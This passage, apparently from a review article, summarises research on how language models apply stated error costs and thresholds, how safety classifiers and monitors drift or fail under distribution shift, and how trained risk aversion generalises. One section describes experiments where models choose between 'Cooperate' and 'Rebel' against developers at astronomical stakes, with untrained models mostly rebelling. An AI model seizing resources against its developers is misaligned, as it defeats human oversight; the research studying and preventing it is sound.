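The models also leaned toward HIGH when the prompt stated no cost ratio, giving that verdict to between 51 and 72 percent of the women without diabetes. Adding a sentence that said the two errors cost the same pushed all four models toward LOW. Liu and colleagues also tried telling the models to err toward HIGH or LOW when uncertain. This spread the error rates more widely, but it still didn't clearly separate the effects of different ratios favoring the same verdict.

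The models failed even though the relevant information was present in their internal activity. Liu and colleagues trained probes on this activity that ranked the patients by risk about as well as conventional classifiers trained on the same dataset, scoring between 0.81 and 0.83 (chance is 0.5). Other probes identified which error the prompt had made worse. This is unsurprising in the early layers, since the prompts differ, but the probes could also do it in deeper layers, where the patient's risk was readable too and the verdict was forming.

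Internal activity in Llama-3.1-70B helps to explain the failures. Raising the cost of a miss changed this activity in largely the same way as raising the cost of a false alarm, although the two should push the verdict in opposite directions. Between 68 and 94 percent of the response was common to both. This evidence is correlational, because Liu and colleagues did not alter the activity to see whether the verdicts changed.

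### Writing out the calculation

A model that must answer in one word can't first work out a threshold in writing. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested six newer small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families with and without written reasoning. They wrote 200 cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as medicine, finance and education. Each model first gave a probability with no costs in the prompt. Then, in a fresh conversation where the prompt included the costs, it gave both a probability and a decision.

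This design distinguishes two mistakes. In one case, needless support for a student costs 100 and failing to support one who then drops out costs 1,000, so support is warranted when the chance of dropping out is above 9.1 percent. A model that estimates a 30 percent chance and withholds support has misapplied the costs. If its estimate is 30 percent without the costs and 60 percent with them, the costs have changed its estimate of how likely the student is to drop out.

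When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given, and larger models did barely better. Written reasoning reduced that share to between 5 and 8 percent for Gemma 4 12B and the two larger Qwen models. For the three smaller models, it stayed at 15 percent or more even with reasoning or a worked example in the prompt.

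Reasoning was less reliable at keeping probabilities stable. When models answered directly, being told the costs shifted their probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points beyond what random variation would explain. With reasoning or a worked example, the shift was 10 to 27 points. Yamin and colleagues measured only the size of these shifts, not their direction, so it is unclear from the published figures whether the models raised their estimates when misses were costly. If they did, they were counting the asymmetry twice.

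They also replaced one or both costs in some prompts with an irrelevant sentence. These prompts don't give enough information to set a threshold, so the right response is to name the missing cost and make no decision. Answering directly, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11 to 43 percent of cases. An operator who sets the cost of a miss at 1,000 but omits the cost of a false alarm will probably still get a confident verdict.

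### How far a stated base rate should move the answer

An operator can also shift the boundary between yes and no by telling the model how common each class is. The ideal verdict depends on the odds of harm multiplied by the cost ratio, so multiplying the odds of harm by 16 has the same effect as making misses 16 times as costly. This makes base rates a useful comparison with costs, and the ideal shift is easy to calculate.

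Laubrock told models that either 20 or 80 percent of a set of German texts came from an AI, then asked who had written each one. Suppose a text's style is twice as likely in AI writing as in human writing. If 20 percent of the texts are AI-written, the odds that an AI wrote this one start at 1 to 4, and the style doubles them to 1 to 2, a probability of 33 percent. If 80 percent are AI-written, the odds start at 4 to 1 and become 8 to 1, or 89 percent. For a text whose style is half as likely in AI writing, the probability is 11 percent with the lower share and 67 percent with the higher one. In both examples, the higher share multiplies the odds by 16, so an ideal judge who accepts the stated share would raise the log-odds for every text by ln 16, or 2.77.

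Laubrock compared six base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had also gone through post-training to turn them into assistants.

| Models | Average shift in log-odds | Factor by which the odds grew |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal judge | 2.77 | 16 |
| Six base models | 0.18 to 1.40 | 1.2 to 4 |
| Five post-trained models | 3.67 to 10.93 | 39 to 56,000 |
| OLMo 3 Think (post-trained) | 1.21 | 3.4 |

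The base models shifted by 6 to 51 percent of the ideal amount, and five of the six post-trained models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. The base models shifted about equally on all texts, as an ideal judge would, while the post-trained models shifted much more on some texts than on others.

Some of the overshoot arose because post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds for everything, including ordinary differences between texts. Relative to the spread between texts, the base rate gained weight in five of the six families, but by less than in the raw figures. Wording also affected the shift, which fell from 10.65 to 5.61 in post-trained Gemma 3 4B when the human share was named first instead of the AI share.

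A large shift in log-odds did not always change the verdicts. Laubrock made 72 comparisons across models, training stages, sets of texts and orders of the answer options. In 48 of them, the higher AI share moved the criterion toward "AI". In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text at both shares.

If Liu and colleagues' log-odds can be read in the same way, their tenfold change in cost should have produced a shift of ln 10, or 2.3. The largest shift in the right direction was 0.71. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that costs are harder for models to use than base rates, possibly because a statement that most texts are AI-written directly favours one verdict, while a statement about costs requires the model to first work out which mistake each verdict risks.

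### From small open models to frontier models

The broadest test of frontier models comes from emergency medicine. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used 1,248 variants of the cases from the ChatGPT Health test described earlier. They told six models, each at three levels of reasoning, how bad a missed emergency was relative to a needless referral to an emergency department, using ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. For each ratio they gave, they estimated the ratio that best explained the model's referrals, based on the probabilities it had stated in a separate conversation.

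| Models | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, even with minimal reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4, with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4, without reasoning | Hardly moved |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Moved in the right direction, but too little, especially at extreme ratios |

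Stating the probability threshold instead of the cost ratio gave similar results. Every model saw the same cases, so the task itself can't explain why some hardly changed their verdicts. Models seem to roughly follow the ratio if they are capable or write out their reasoning, though the Claude models show that even capable ones may follow it only partly.

The four models in the diabetes experiment had neither advantage, so their failures are poor evidence about GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 Terra but much better evidence about cheap screening systems. An operator with millions of items to check has good reason to choose a small model and a one-word answer, the combination that responded worst to being told which error matters more.

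Stating the costs more emphatically is unlikely to help such a system much. The diabetes probes detected both the risk and which error was worse inside models that failed to combine the two properly. Reasoning lets a model combine them in writing. Where that is too slow, ordinary code can apply the threshold to a probability the model gave without seeing the costs.

The evidence on frontier models is also mixed. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout all struggled to adopt a stated set of costs in four diagnosis tasks, where they could also defer the decision. The triage experiment did not test the change to the cost sentence that reversed Qwen-2.5-32B's response, so a frontier model that does well with one wording may not do well with another.

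A model's preference for one answer word can also affect its verdict. Dong and colleagues asked 16 open models whether using a tool was wise and, in reversed versions, whether it was a mistake. In four of the models, most of the apparent reluctance to use the tool was a preference for the word "No". A screening model with this preference would flag fewer items when asked whether each is harmful and more when asked whether each is safe.

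Frontier models look better here than they did on factual questions, where GPT-5 and others would have scored higher at strict thresholds by never answering. This is partly because Smolin and Wilder, like the triage researchers, compared each model's decisions with its own probabilities, so overconfidence did not count against it, whereas the scoring on factual questions penalises every wrong answer.

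Most of the models in the triage experiment ranked patients well but gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so a model can follow its instructions faithfully and still make poor decisions. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital choose its threshold by testing the model on a modest sample of the hospital's own reviewed cases. This corrects for consistent errors in the probabilities as long as the relationship between the model's estimates and actual outcomes stays stable.

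## Does a threshold set on one population hold on another?

A hospital that sets a threshold on reviewed cases will later see different patients, and a platform that tunes a filter in January will see different posts in June. Researchers call this distribution shift. The break-even threshold of 1/21 stays the same because it depends only on the error costs. But the scores may become less accurate, so an item scored at 10 percent may no longer have a 10 percent chance of being harmful.

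*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on moderating toxic comments, describes three kinds of shift. In label shift, the base rate of harmful items changes, but harmful and harmless items each look the same as before. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but any given input is as likely to be harmful as before. In concept drift, the same input now deserves a different label, perhaps because the rules have changed.

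### When the base rate changes

Suppose a platform calibrates its classifier on a forum where 10 percent of items are harmful and then uses it on one where 1 percent are. A score of 30 percent reflects both the evidence in the item and the old base rate, and only the evidence carries over. The correction is easiest in odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of harm at the new base rate ÷ odds of harm at the old one)

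A score of 30 percent means odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The odds at the base rate fall from 1/9 to 1/99, which is a factor of 11, so the item's odds fall to 0.039. That is a probability of about 3.8 percent, below the 4.8 percent threshold, so the classifier should now allow an item that it was right to flag before. (If it can refer items at a cost of 0.5, it should refer this one in both forums.)

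Moving the threshold has the same effect as correcting every score. On the new forum, the right cut-off for the uncorrected scores is 35.5 percent. An operator who leaves it at 4.8 percent is acting as if a miss were 220 times as bad as a false alarm. In the earlier example of 10,000 items, 100 of them harmful, and a sensitivity (d′) of 2, the classifier with the 4.8 percent cut-off catches 92 harmful items but raises about 2,710 false alarms. Its total error cost is about 2,870, compared with 1,200 after the correction and 2,000 for allowing everything.

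When the base rate rises and the scores aren't corrected, the extra cost comes from misses. If the rate went from 1 to 10 percent, the classifier would miss 421 of 1,000 harmful items, compared with 81 if the scores were corrected, and the total cost would be 8,740 instead of 4,080.

The correction is valid only if the original scores were calibrated and if harmful and harmless content each look the same as before. A lower base rate doesn't show that these conditions hold. The new forum may have less harmful content only because fewer people there discuss weapons, in which case a post about weapons that scored 30 percent may still have a 30 percent chance of being harmful. Correcting that score to 3.8 percent would lead the classifier to allow the post, at an expected cost of 6 instead of 0.7. An operator can check by labelling 50 items from the new forum with uncorrected scores near 30 percent.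 About 15 will be harmful if the scores carried over unchanged, and about 2 if the correction applies.

The operator also needs the new base rate. Xin and colleagues mention a method that estimates it from the classifier's own verdicts, without new labels. The even-handed classifier in the first example flagged 84 percent of harmful items and 16 percent of harmless ones, so it would flag 22.8 percent of all items at a base rate of 10 percent and 16.7 percent at a base rate of 1 percent. The operator can work backwards from the share flagged to the base rate, but a precise estimate takes a lot of traffic. With 1,000 items, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, too large to tell 1 percent from 4 percent. With 100,000 items, it is about 0.3 points.

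### When the inputs change

Covariate shift would not be a problem if the score gave the exact probability of harm for every input, but real scores are at best right on average over a group of items. Suppose that nine in ten of the items scored at 4 percent are ordinary messages with a 2 percent chance of harm, and the rest are messages in a new slang with a 22 percent chance. The average is 4 percent, so the score is calibrated, and the classifier allows them all. If slang messages grow to half of this group, the average chance of harm rises to 12 percent, but the classifier still scores them all at 4 percent and allows them.

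Moon tested a shift of this general kind on small open models. The test used code that showed a model's guess only if the guess's corrected probability of being right exceeded the threshold. Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, whose questions range evenly from obscure subjects to famous ones. At a threshold of 75 percent, the code showed 29 percent of the guesses and scored lower than abstaining on every question would have, so fewer than three quarters of the guesses shown were right. It also scored 0.071 points per question lower than the prompt with the "I abstain" line.

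In the other direction, from PopQA to TriviaQA, the correction was too cautious. It still beat the prompt by 0.104 points at a threshold of 50 percent, with no clear difference at 75 percent. The asymmetry is probably because the models know fewer of the PopQA answers, so a guess that looks safe by TriviaQA standards is less safe on PopQA. This is only one pair of datasets, but it suggests that an operator who fears errors and can't get representative questions should calibrate on questions that are too hard rather than too easy.

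Safety classifiers show the same weakness. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) consider companies that can't label their users' messages because they aren't allowed to read them. The researchers trained a second model on 12 public datasets to estimate the chance that a guard model's verdict was right, then tested it on a thirteenth, repeating this so that each of the 13 served as the test once. They paired three guard models with five such estimators, and the lowest average calibration error for any pairing was 0.206. That error, about 21 percentage points, is more than four times the 4.8 percent threshold, so nobody could usefully apply the threshold to these estimates.

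The ranking was more reliable. In the pairing with the lowest calibration error, the estimator scored a correct verdict above a wrong one 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to decide which verdicts to check first, and advise against reading them as estimates of accuracy. The three guard models could decide 37.5 to 52 percent of cases with a 15 percent error rate if only their highest-ranked verdicts were kept. But those cut-offs came from the labelled test results, which a company that can't read its traffic wouldn't have.

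### When the label changes its meaning

A good threshold can become irrelevant when a policy adds a rule the classifier hasn't learned. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) tested three safety classifiers on a policy that prohibits an assistant from agreeing to a harmful request, even if its reply contains nothing harmful. Two of the classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and Beaver, had learned only to recognize harmful content. On one dataset, the share of violations they caught was about 12 percentage points lower for this rule than for the rules they had learned. The third, WildGuard, had learned the rule and caught 91 percent of violations.

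Lowering the threshold is a poor fix for this, because the score still ranks items by the old rule, so the extra flags will mostly fall on items that nearly broke that rule. The classifier needs examples labelled under the new rule. Sandoval and Topcu used such examples to train small probes that read the classifier's internal activity and reverse verdicts that are probably wrong. On the same dataset, the probes brought the two classifiers' detection of new violations to within 1.8 points of their detection of old ones.

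### When the underlying model changes

A threshold can also fail when the items stay the same, because an update to the model changes the scores. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts from a language model's internal activity and set each threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts. They then replaced the language model with a later version without changing the probes or thresholds. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one.

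The table shows the largest rise and the only fall, which come from different datasets. The last column applies the running example's costs to 10,000 items, 100 of them harmful.

| Update | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | Ranking (1 is perfect) | Total error cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruction-tuned | 1.0% → 15.1% | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 | 1,310 → 1,910 |
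| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | about 1% → 0.06% | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 | 620 → 1,280 |

The ranking hardly changed in either case. If an update raises every score by the same amount, harmful prompts still score above harmless ones as often as before, but more of both cross the threshold. Checking only the ranking would have revealed no problem in any of the 18 tests.

Whether such a drift does harm also depends on the base rate. If 10 percent of the items had been harmful, a 1 percent cap on false alarms would have been far too strict, so the first update would have cut the total cost from 12,170 to 5,540. Because this improvement would have been accidental, nobody should rely on drift to correct a threshold.

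The failures were more common when an instruction-tuned model or a newer base model replaced a base model (8 of 9 tests) than in updates that mostly started from instruction-tuned models (3 of 9). The prompt format also differed between the two groups, so the kind of update may not be the cause.

### Detecting a shift without labels

Labels usually arrive late, so operators watch for changes they can see immediately. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested an alarm that compares a classifier's last 100 or 200 scores with its initial scores and goes off if the largest gap between the two distributions exceeds a limit. In 800 simulated streams covering four classifiers and five kinds of shift, the alarm detected the shift in 86.8 percent of cases, counting only those in which it did not go off on a matching stream without a shift.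 With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 items on average.

These shifts were easy to notice because the streams went from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. An alarm also shows only that the scores have changed, which could mean the classifier is correctly flagging more harmful items. On mixed traffic like a real product's, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong reset the limit using representative traffic.

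Some alarms miss almost every change in the base rate. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested several alarms on language models that choose from a list of options, such as news topics. Alarms based on the model's confidence or on how unusual the inputs looked detected at most 1 percent of base-rate shifts, because each item still looked ordinary and the model's confidence didn't drop. An alarm that counted how often the model chose each option detected 95 to 99 percent, after about 36 items, but it also went off in 6 to 10 percent of streams with no shift.

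Those shifts made some topics 10 or 100 times as common as others. A shift is harder to detect with a screening classifier. If the base rate fell from 10 to 1 percent, the even-handed classifier would be expected to flag 8 items in a window of 50 instead of 11, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

Broad alarms can also miss a small but important change. Xin and colleagues point out that abuse aimed at one group can grow while the overall wording of comments stays much the same. They therefore track several signals, including the share of all comments that are toxic and that the classifier misses. Measuring that share requires labels or a substitute such as delayed reviews.

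Sandoval and Topcu instead used their probes to count verdicts that were probably wrong. When they gradually mixed new categories of harm into recorded traffic, the alarm went off in all 100 runs, but by then the new category typically made up 11.5 percent of the traffic. The alarm also went off falsely 14 times in 90 runs without a new category. In another test, they introduced one category after another and treated each as normal once they had dealt with it. Two of the five sequences ended with a category that set off no alarm, so a monitor whose baseline for normal traffic keeps being updated can gradually lose its ability to detect harm.

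### Recalibrating with and without new labels

Once a shift is confirmed, the most reliable remedy is to label some of the new cases and refit the scores or the threshold. This can take relatively few labels. For one model with 7 billion parameters and a threshold of 75 percent, Moon found that a correction fitted on 100 labelled questions still scored worse than always abstaining. With 200 it scored slightly better than abstaining, and with all 2,540 only a little better than with 200.

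Recalibration's effect on coverage, the share of cases a model decides, varies, and it can even increase coverage. Saeed and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 300 labelled requests of an unfamiliar kind and used 160 more to set a threshold for them. The model went from deciding none of these requests to deciding 67 percent, with an error rate of 3.5 percent. The same procedure failed on financial news, where the model decided 7 percent of cases and got 27 percent of those wrong. A sample of 160 is too small to set a dependable threshold if the model can decide only a few of the cases.

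Meeting a stricter standard takes more labels. After each alarm, Sandoval and Topcu refitted their probes until the detection and false-alarm rates were both within five percentage points of their former levels. This succeeded in 79 of 100 cases, with a median of 600 labels and a maximum of 1,500. But the refitted probes caught more harmful items than the old ones in only 44 of those 79 cases, so many of the refits only confirmed that the system was still acceptable. Retraining the classifier can achieve more. Xin and colleagues updated theirs on labelled comments chosen because the model was likely to get them wrong, and the share of toxic comments it caught in an unfamiliar dataset rose from 71 to 85 percent.

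An update to the underlying model takes less work to handle, because the operator can reuse old examples. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the new model and picked the threshold that flagged 1 percent of them. This brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests, without new labels. It doesn't restore detection, which in one test was 40 percent before the update and 35 percent after the threshold was reset. It also works only if the stored prompts still resemble the harmless prompts people send.

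Shire and Kim also tried a riskier method, choosing the new threshold so that the same share of fresh, unlabelled traffic scored above it as before. This works if the base rate, the share of traffic that is harmful, stays steady. When that share rose from 1 to 5 percent, the method raised the threshold to keep the flagged share the same, even though there was more to flag. Detection fell from about 40 percent to between 21 and 23 percent on one dataset, and from about 70 to 32 percent on the other.

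Another method needs no new labels and gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new traffic. Leong found that it failed silently for three of four classifiers. The old and new cases were so easy to tell apart that every old case received the minimum weight, so the adjustment had no effect. Compressing the internal data first helped two of the classifiers with one kind of shift.

### Adjusting the threshold from user feedback

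Some products collect thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings on their answers, which are labels that are easy to collect. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) uses these ratings to adjust a confidence threshold continuously. The method keeps a weight for each of 1,000 possible thresholds, picks a threshold at random according to the weights, and updates the weights after each question.

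The method can use one user reaction to update many thresholds. If a user marks an answer given with 70 percent confidence as wrong, the method lowers the weight of every threshold up to 70 percent, because each would have let the same error through. If the model abstains, the user has no answer to rate, and the abstention shows only that every threshold above the model's confidence in the withheld answer would also have led it to abstain.

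The method's guarantee holds even if someone chooses the questions to cause errors, whereas the guaranteed cut-offs described earlier need new cases to come from the same source as the old ones. As the number of questions T grows, any excess of the error rate over its target shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, as long as the model keeps answering a reasonable share of them. But the guarantee covers only the stream as a whole. Lee and colleagues mixed easy and hard questions in streams of 60,000, with a target error rate of 10 percent. With GPT-5.4, the error rate was 7.0 percent when a fifth of the questions were hard and 13.8 percent when four fifths were. Across the models and mixtures they tested, it stayed near 5 to 7 percent on the easy questions and 16 to 21 percent on the hard ones, so people who mostly ask hard questions would have had an error rate above the target.

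In exchange, the method abstains more often when the questions get harder or the confidence scores get worse. It also needs a lot of feedback. In these experiments another language model supplied feedback for every answer, but real users rate few answers. A screening classifier's feedback would also be lopsided, because people will complain when it flags their harmless posts, while a harmful item it allows may go unnoticed.

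### Allowing a detected shift only to add caution

An operator with no labels or feedback can still decide in advance how to respond to an alarm that the data has shifted. Saeed and colleagues set one threshold on ordinary data and another on data from two unrelated shifts. The model uses the stricter of the two for unfamiliar-looking inputs, and for all inputs after an alarm, so a detected shift can make it abstain more but never less.

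They ran 27 tests, one for each combination of nine shifted datasets and three training runs, and counted how often the error rate among decided cases exceeded its target. Each cell gives the number of tests that exceeded the target and the average coverage.

| Model and target error rate | Ordinary threshold | Stricter threshold for unfamiliar inputs | Stricter threshold for all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
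| Qwen3-4B, 10% | 6 tests; 60.4% | 6 tests; 60.1% | 2 tests; 52.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20% | 14 tests; 68.0% | 12 tests; 67.2% | 4 tests; 56.8% |

Applying the stricter threshold only to unfamiliar inputs made little difference. Applying it to all inputs worked much better, but lowered coverage by 7.4 and 10.4 percentage points compared with the selective rule. Saeed and colleagues noticed this only when they analysed the results, so it needs confirming on new data. In the running example, a 7.4-point loss would mean 74 more referrals per 1,000 items, at a cost of 37, which is worthwhile if it prevents two misses and the reviewers have time.

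Switching to the stricter threshold after an alarm helped in most of the simulated streams. On exam questions from many subjects, the share of streams with an error rate above the 10 percent limit fell from 98 to 44 percent for the smaller model, but only from 100 to 84 percent for the larger one. On customer requests, half of which fitted none of the specific options, the switch made the smaller model's results worse. Its coverage fell from 14 to 5 percent, the remaining answers were no more accurate, and the share of streams over the limit rose from 20 to 38 percent. On two other datasets, no useful threshold existed for this model because even its most confident 5 percent of decisions were wrong 30 to 60 percent of the time.

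The rule also requires that the classifier be able to abstain. A classifier that can only flag or allow has no action that is cautious under every shift. Suppose its operator responded to each alarm by lowering the threshold for flagging. If the base rate fell from 10 to 1 percent, the operator would lower the threshold from 4.8 percent when it should rise to 35.5 percent.

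## Does trained or instructed caution survive new wording, formats and stakes?

An operator who sets a threshold in ordinary code can refit it when the items being classified change. Caution that comes from training or a prompt is harder to adjust. It has to carry over to situations the developer never tried, and it can fail to do so even when the model's probabilities stay accurate.

Researchers have studied this question mostly with gambles. The prompt gives every probability, so a bad choice reflects the model's attitude to risk or its arithmetic, not a poor probability estimate.

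### From $100 prizes to astronomical ones

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) study the largest jump in stakes in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They are concerned with AI agents that might turn against their developers. An agent that values each extra dollar less than the last would prefer a modest, likely payment for cooperating to a small chance of seizing a fortune. Developers can afford to train this attitude only with small prizes, but an agent deciding whether to turn against them would be choosing between enormous ones.

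The target is an agent with the utility function

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x),

where x is the change in its wealth in dollars. Suppose this agent can take a sure sum or a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. The flip's expected utility is −(0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5) = −0.684, which is also the utility of a sure $38. The agent therefore takes a sure $40 over the flip, even though the flip pays $50 on average. It still accepts good bets. A 75 percent chance of $600 is worth about $138 to it, so it prefers that gamble to a sure $5. But the curve flattens quickly, and a coin flip for $1,000 is worth about $69, as is a coin flip for a billion.

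Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes up to $100, then tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Such sums exceed the world economy, so the researchers used the prompts to tell the model that the sums represented correspondingly vast resources. The model chose between "Cooperate", which offered a smaller prize with a higher probability, and "Rebel", which offered a far larger prize with a lower probability.

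| Method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Fine-tuning on worked answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | about 70% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO) | 52% |
| Adding a pattern to the model's internal activity (steering) | 39% |

The caution clearly carried over to the larger stakes, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in smaller and larger Qwen models and in two other model families. But even the best versions chose the risky option about 30 percent of the time. The researchers also trained a separate model to score answers, which is easier than producing them. It gave the higher score to the answer with the correct degree of caution in 99.6 percent of comparisons.

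Tie training is ordinary fine-tuning in which some questions have exactly tied best options. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, repeated the method with 1,000 questions, 300 of which had two or three options tied for best. For the target agent, the coin flip for $100 and a sure $37.99 would tie. In the screening example, the two choices tie when an item's probability of harm is exactly 1/21. Ties could in principle teach the right degree of caution more precisely than easy questions, because a tie marks the point where the preference should switch, while many degrees of caution give the right answer to an easy question.

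The results don't establish that trained or instructed caution survives new wording, formats and stakes. Tie training matched ordinary fine-tuning on Qwen3-8B. At astronomical stakes in the newer study, tie training produced 87 percent safe choices on Gemma-4-31B, compared with 34 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. On Qwen3.8-27B, both methods produced only about 12 percent. Each of these newer figures comes from a single training run.

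Even without special training, some models grow more cautious as the stakes rise. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the risk premium, the share of expected money a model would give up for certainty. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5 percent at the lowest stakes and roughly 15 percent at $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up nothing at $10 and about 8 percent at the highest stakes. Two open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes. The frontier models may be reproducing human habits from their training data, or later training may have made them careful about serious consequences. Either way, an operator who tests a model only on trivial cases could misjudge how it will behave on serious ones.

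### Describing a cautious character

Dhoot and colleagues asked whether a description of the model's character would generalise better than worked answers. They wrote 12 versions of a "constitution", a list of 8 to 13 first-person statements. One begins "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control", and another includes "I am risk-averse, not timid". Each version also contains the utility function and an instruction to write out the calculation before choosing.

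They put each description in the prompt and, separately, trained the model on it through distillation. In distillation, the model answers questions without the description, and training makes its words more like those it would have produced with the description in the prompt. The training questions were open-ended, such as whether to leave a stable job for a riskier one with a 20 percent raise, and contained no menus of gambles.

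On the original menus, when prompted with the version of the description that worked best for it, each of the four models made the target choice 85 to 88 percent of the time, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes. After distillation, the two Gemma models made that choice about as often (86 and 91 percent), but the two Qwen models made it much less often (54 and 39 percent).

On all four models, descriptions written as statements of identity led to more safe choices than those written as procedures beginning "When" or "Whenever". For the shortest description on Gemma-4-31B, the averages were 83 percent for identity statements and 56 percent for procedures. Adding worked examples generally didn't help. As a side effect, distillation made all four models more inclined to choose quick rewards over later ones.

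### When the format changes

Dhoot and colleagues then changed the form of the question in four ways. They embedded the decision in a larger task, required the model to act through a software tool, replaced numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", or asked the model to split a budget instead of picking an option. The table shows the average percentage of target choices across the four formats.

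| Model | Untrained | Description in prompt | Description distilled | Fine-tuning | Tie training | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55 | 82 | 90 | 55 | 57 | 52 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 | 92 | 95 | 46 | 50 | 49 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 47 | 73 | 77 | 85 | 83 | 46 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53 | 85 | 75 | 63 | 83 | 51 |

On the Qwen models, the distilled description scored far higher than the three methods that trained on menus. On Gemma-4-12B, fine-tuning and tie training scored higher than the description, and on Gemma-4-31B only tie training did. The comparison somewhat favours the description, because each of its scores is from the best of 12 versions (chosen on the original menus), while each of the other methods had one run.

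The menu-trained models struggled partly because of the format itself. When asked to split a budget, the fine-tuned Qwen models usually replied in the style of their training answers and put everything into the gamble.

The distilled Qwen models did much better on unfamiliar formats than on the original menus. A likely reason is that the menu test told models to think briefly and not to explain their calculations, while the new formats did not. When splitting a budget, they typically wrote 2,500 to 3,900 tokens (words or parts of words). Their caution may therefore depend on having room to calculate, which they would not have in a screening system that requires a one-word verdict.

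Without any training, the prompt beat all three menu-trained methods on every model except Gemma-4-12B. Stated penalties had little effect on abstention on factual questions, but here the prompt explained the whole calculation and the questions supplied the probabilities, or at least words for them, so the model had fewer steps to get wrong. However, the caution lasts only as long as the description stays in the prompt.

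### Cautious by the wrong amount

Gemma-4-31B with the distilled description made the cautious choice every time in three of the four new formats. A model that always avoids risk would get the same score, so Dhoot and colleagues wrote 64 further questions near the target agent's point of indifference. In each, the target agent would take the gamble, but an agent ten times as risk-averse would refuse it. The distilled model refused all 64 gambles. When splitting a budget, it also put nothing into the gamble, usually replying in two tokens. With the same description in its prompt, the model got all 64 questions right, so distillation had preserved the caution but lost the calculation that limits it.

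These near-threshold questions are just as misleading on their own. All four untrained models got every one right because they tend to gamble whatever the odds. A model has to pass both kinds of test to show that it has learned how cautious to be. The distilled Qwen3.8-27B did, scoring 95 percent on the changed formats and 98 percent near the threshold. This is the study's best evidence that training can teach more than a habit of choosing the safe-looking option. If the screening classifier failed the way Gemma did, it would flag an item with a 3 percent chance of harm, which it should allow under the stated error costs.

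### Thresholds that were missing from the training

Gambles leave out the hardest part of most real decisions, which is judging one's own chance of being right. Moon tried to train OLMo 3 7B to use that judgment when deciding whether to answer, using 2,276 trivia questions, each with several instructions. When the prompt stated a threshold of 50 or 90 percent, the model was supposed to answer only if a calibrated estimate of its accuracy exceeded the threshold. It was supposed to answer whenever the prompt stated no threshold or forbade abstention.

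The trained model behaved erratically at thresholds it hadn't seen. It answered 31 percent of questions at the 50 percent threshold, which it had seen in training, but only 17 percent at the 30 percent threshold, where it should have answered more. At thresholds of 60, 75 and 90 percent, it answered 4, 1 and 0 percent of questions. Training at the 90 percent threshold may have caused some of this, because only 3.3 percent of those examples called for an answer. The model was in effect learning one moderate rule and one that nearly always meant "abstain", with little guidance on what to do in between.

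Moon then trained another version at four thresholds (30, 50, 70 and 90 percent). It answered 64 percent of questions at a threshold of 30 percent, 27 percent at 50 percent and 5 percent at 75 percent. The share of questions with inconsistent decisions, such as answering at a strict threshold after abstaining at a looser one, fell from 14.6 to 0.1 percent. This version scored better than always abstaining at the unseen thresholds of 40 and 60 percent, but not at 75 percent. It also failed a test Moon had set before the run, because its decisions at an unseen threshold never matched the training rule for that threshold better than the rule for a neighbouring one. The training therefore fixed the problem only partly, and the evidence comes from a single run with 50 percent more training examples, which could account for some of the improvement.

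The method worked better on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. After training only at thresholds of 50 and 90 percent, it scored 0.088 points per question at the unseen threshold of 75 percent, up from −0.054 before training. Always abstaining scores 0. Qwen knew more of the training answers, so 29 percent of its examples at the strict threshold called for an answer, which may have made it easier to learn when to answer. It also chose questions better when trained on its own record of right and wrong answers than when trained on another model's. For OLMo 3, the two records worked about equally well, which suggests that it had learned which questions are hard in general and little about its own knowledge. The Qwen result again comes from one run, on 500 questions.

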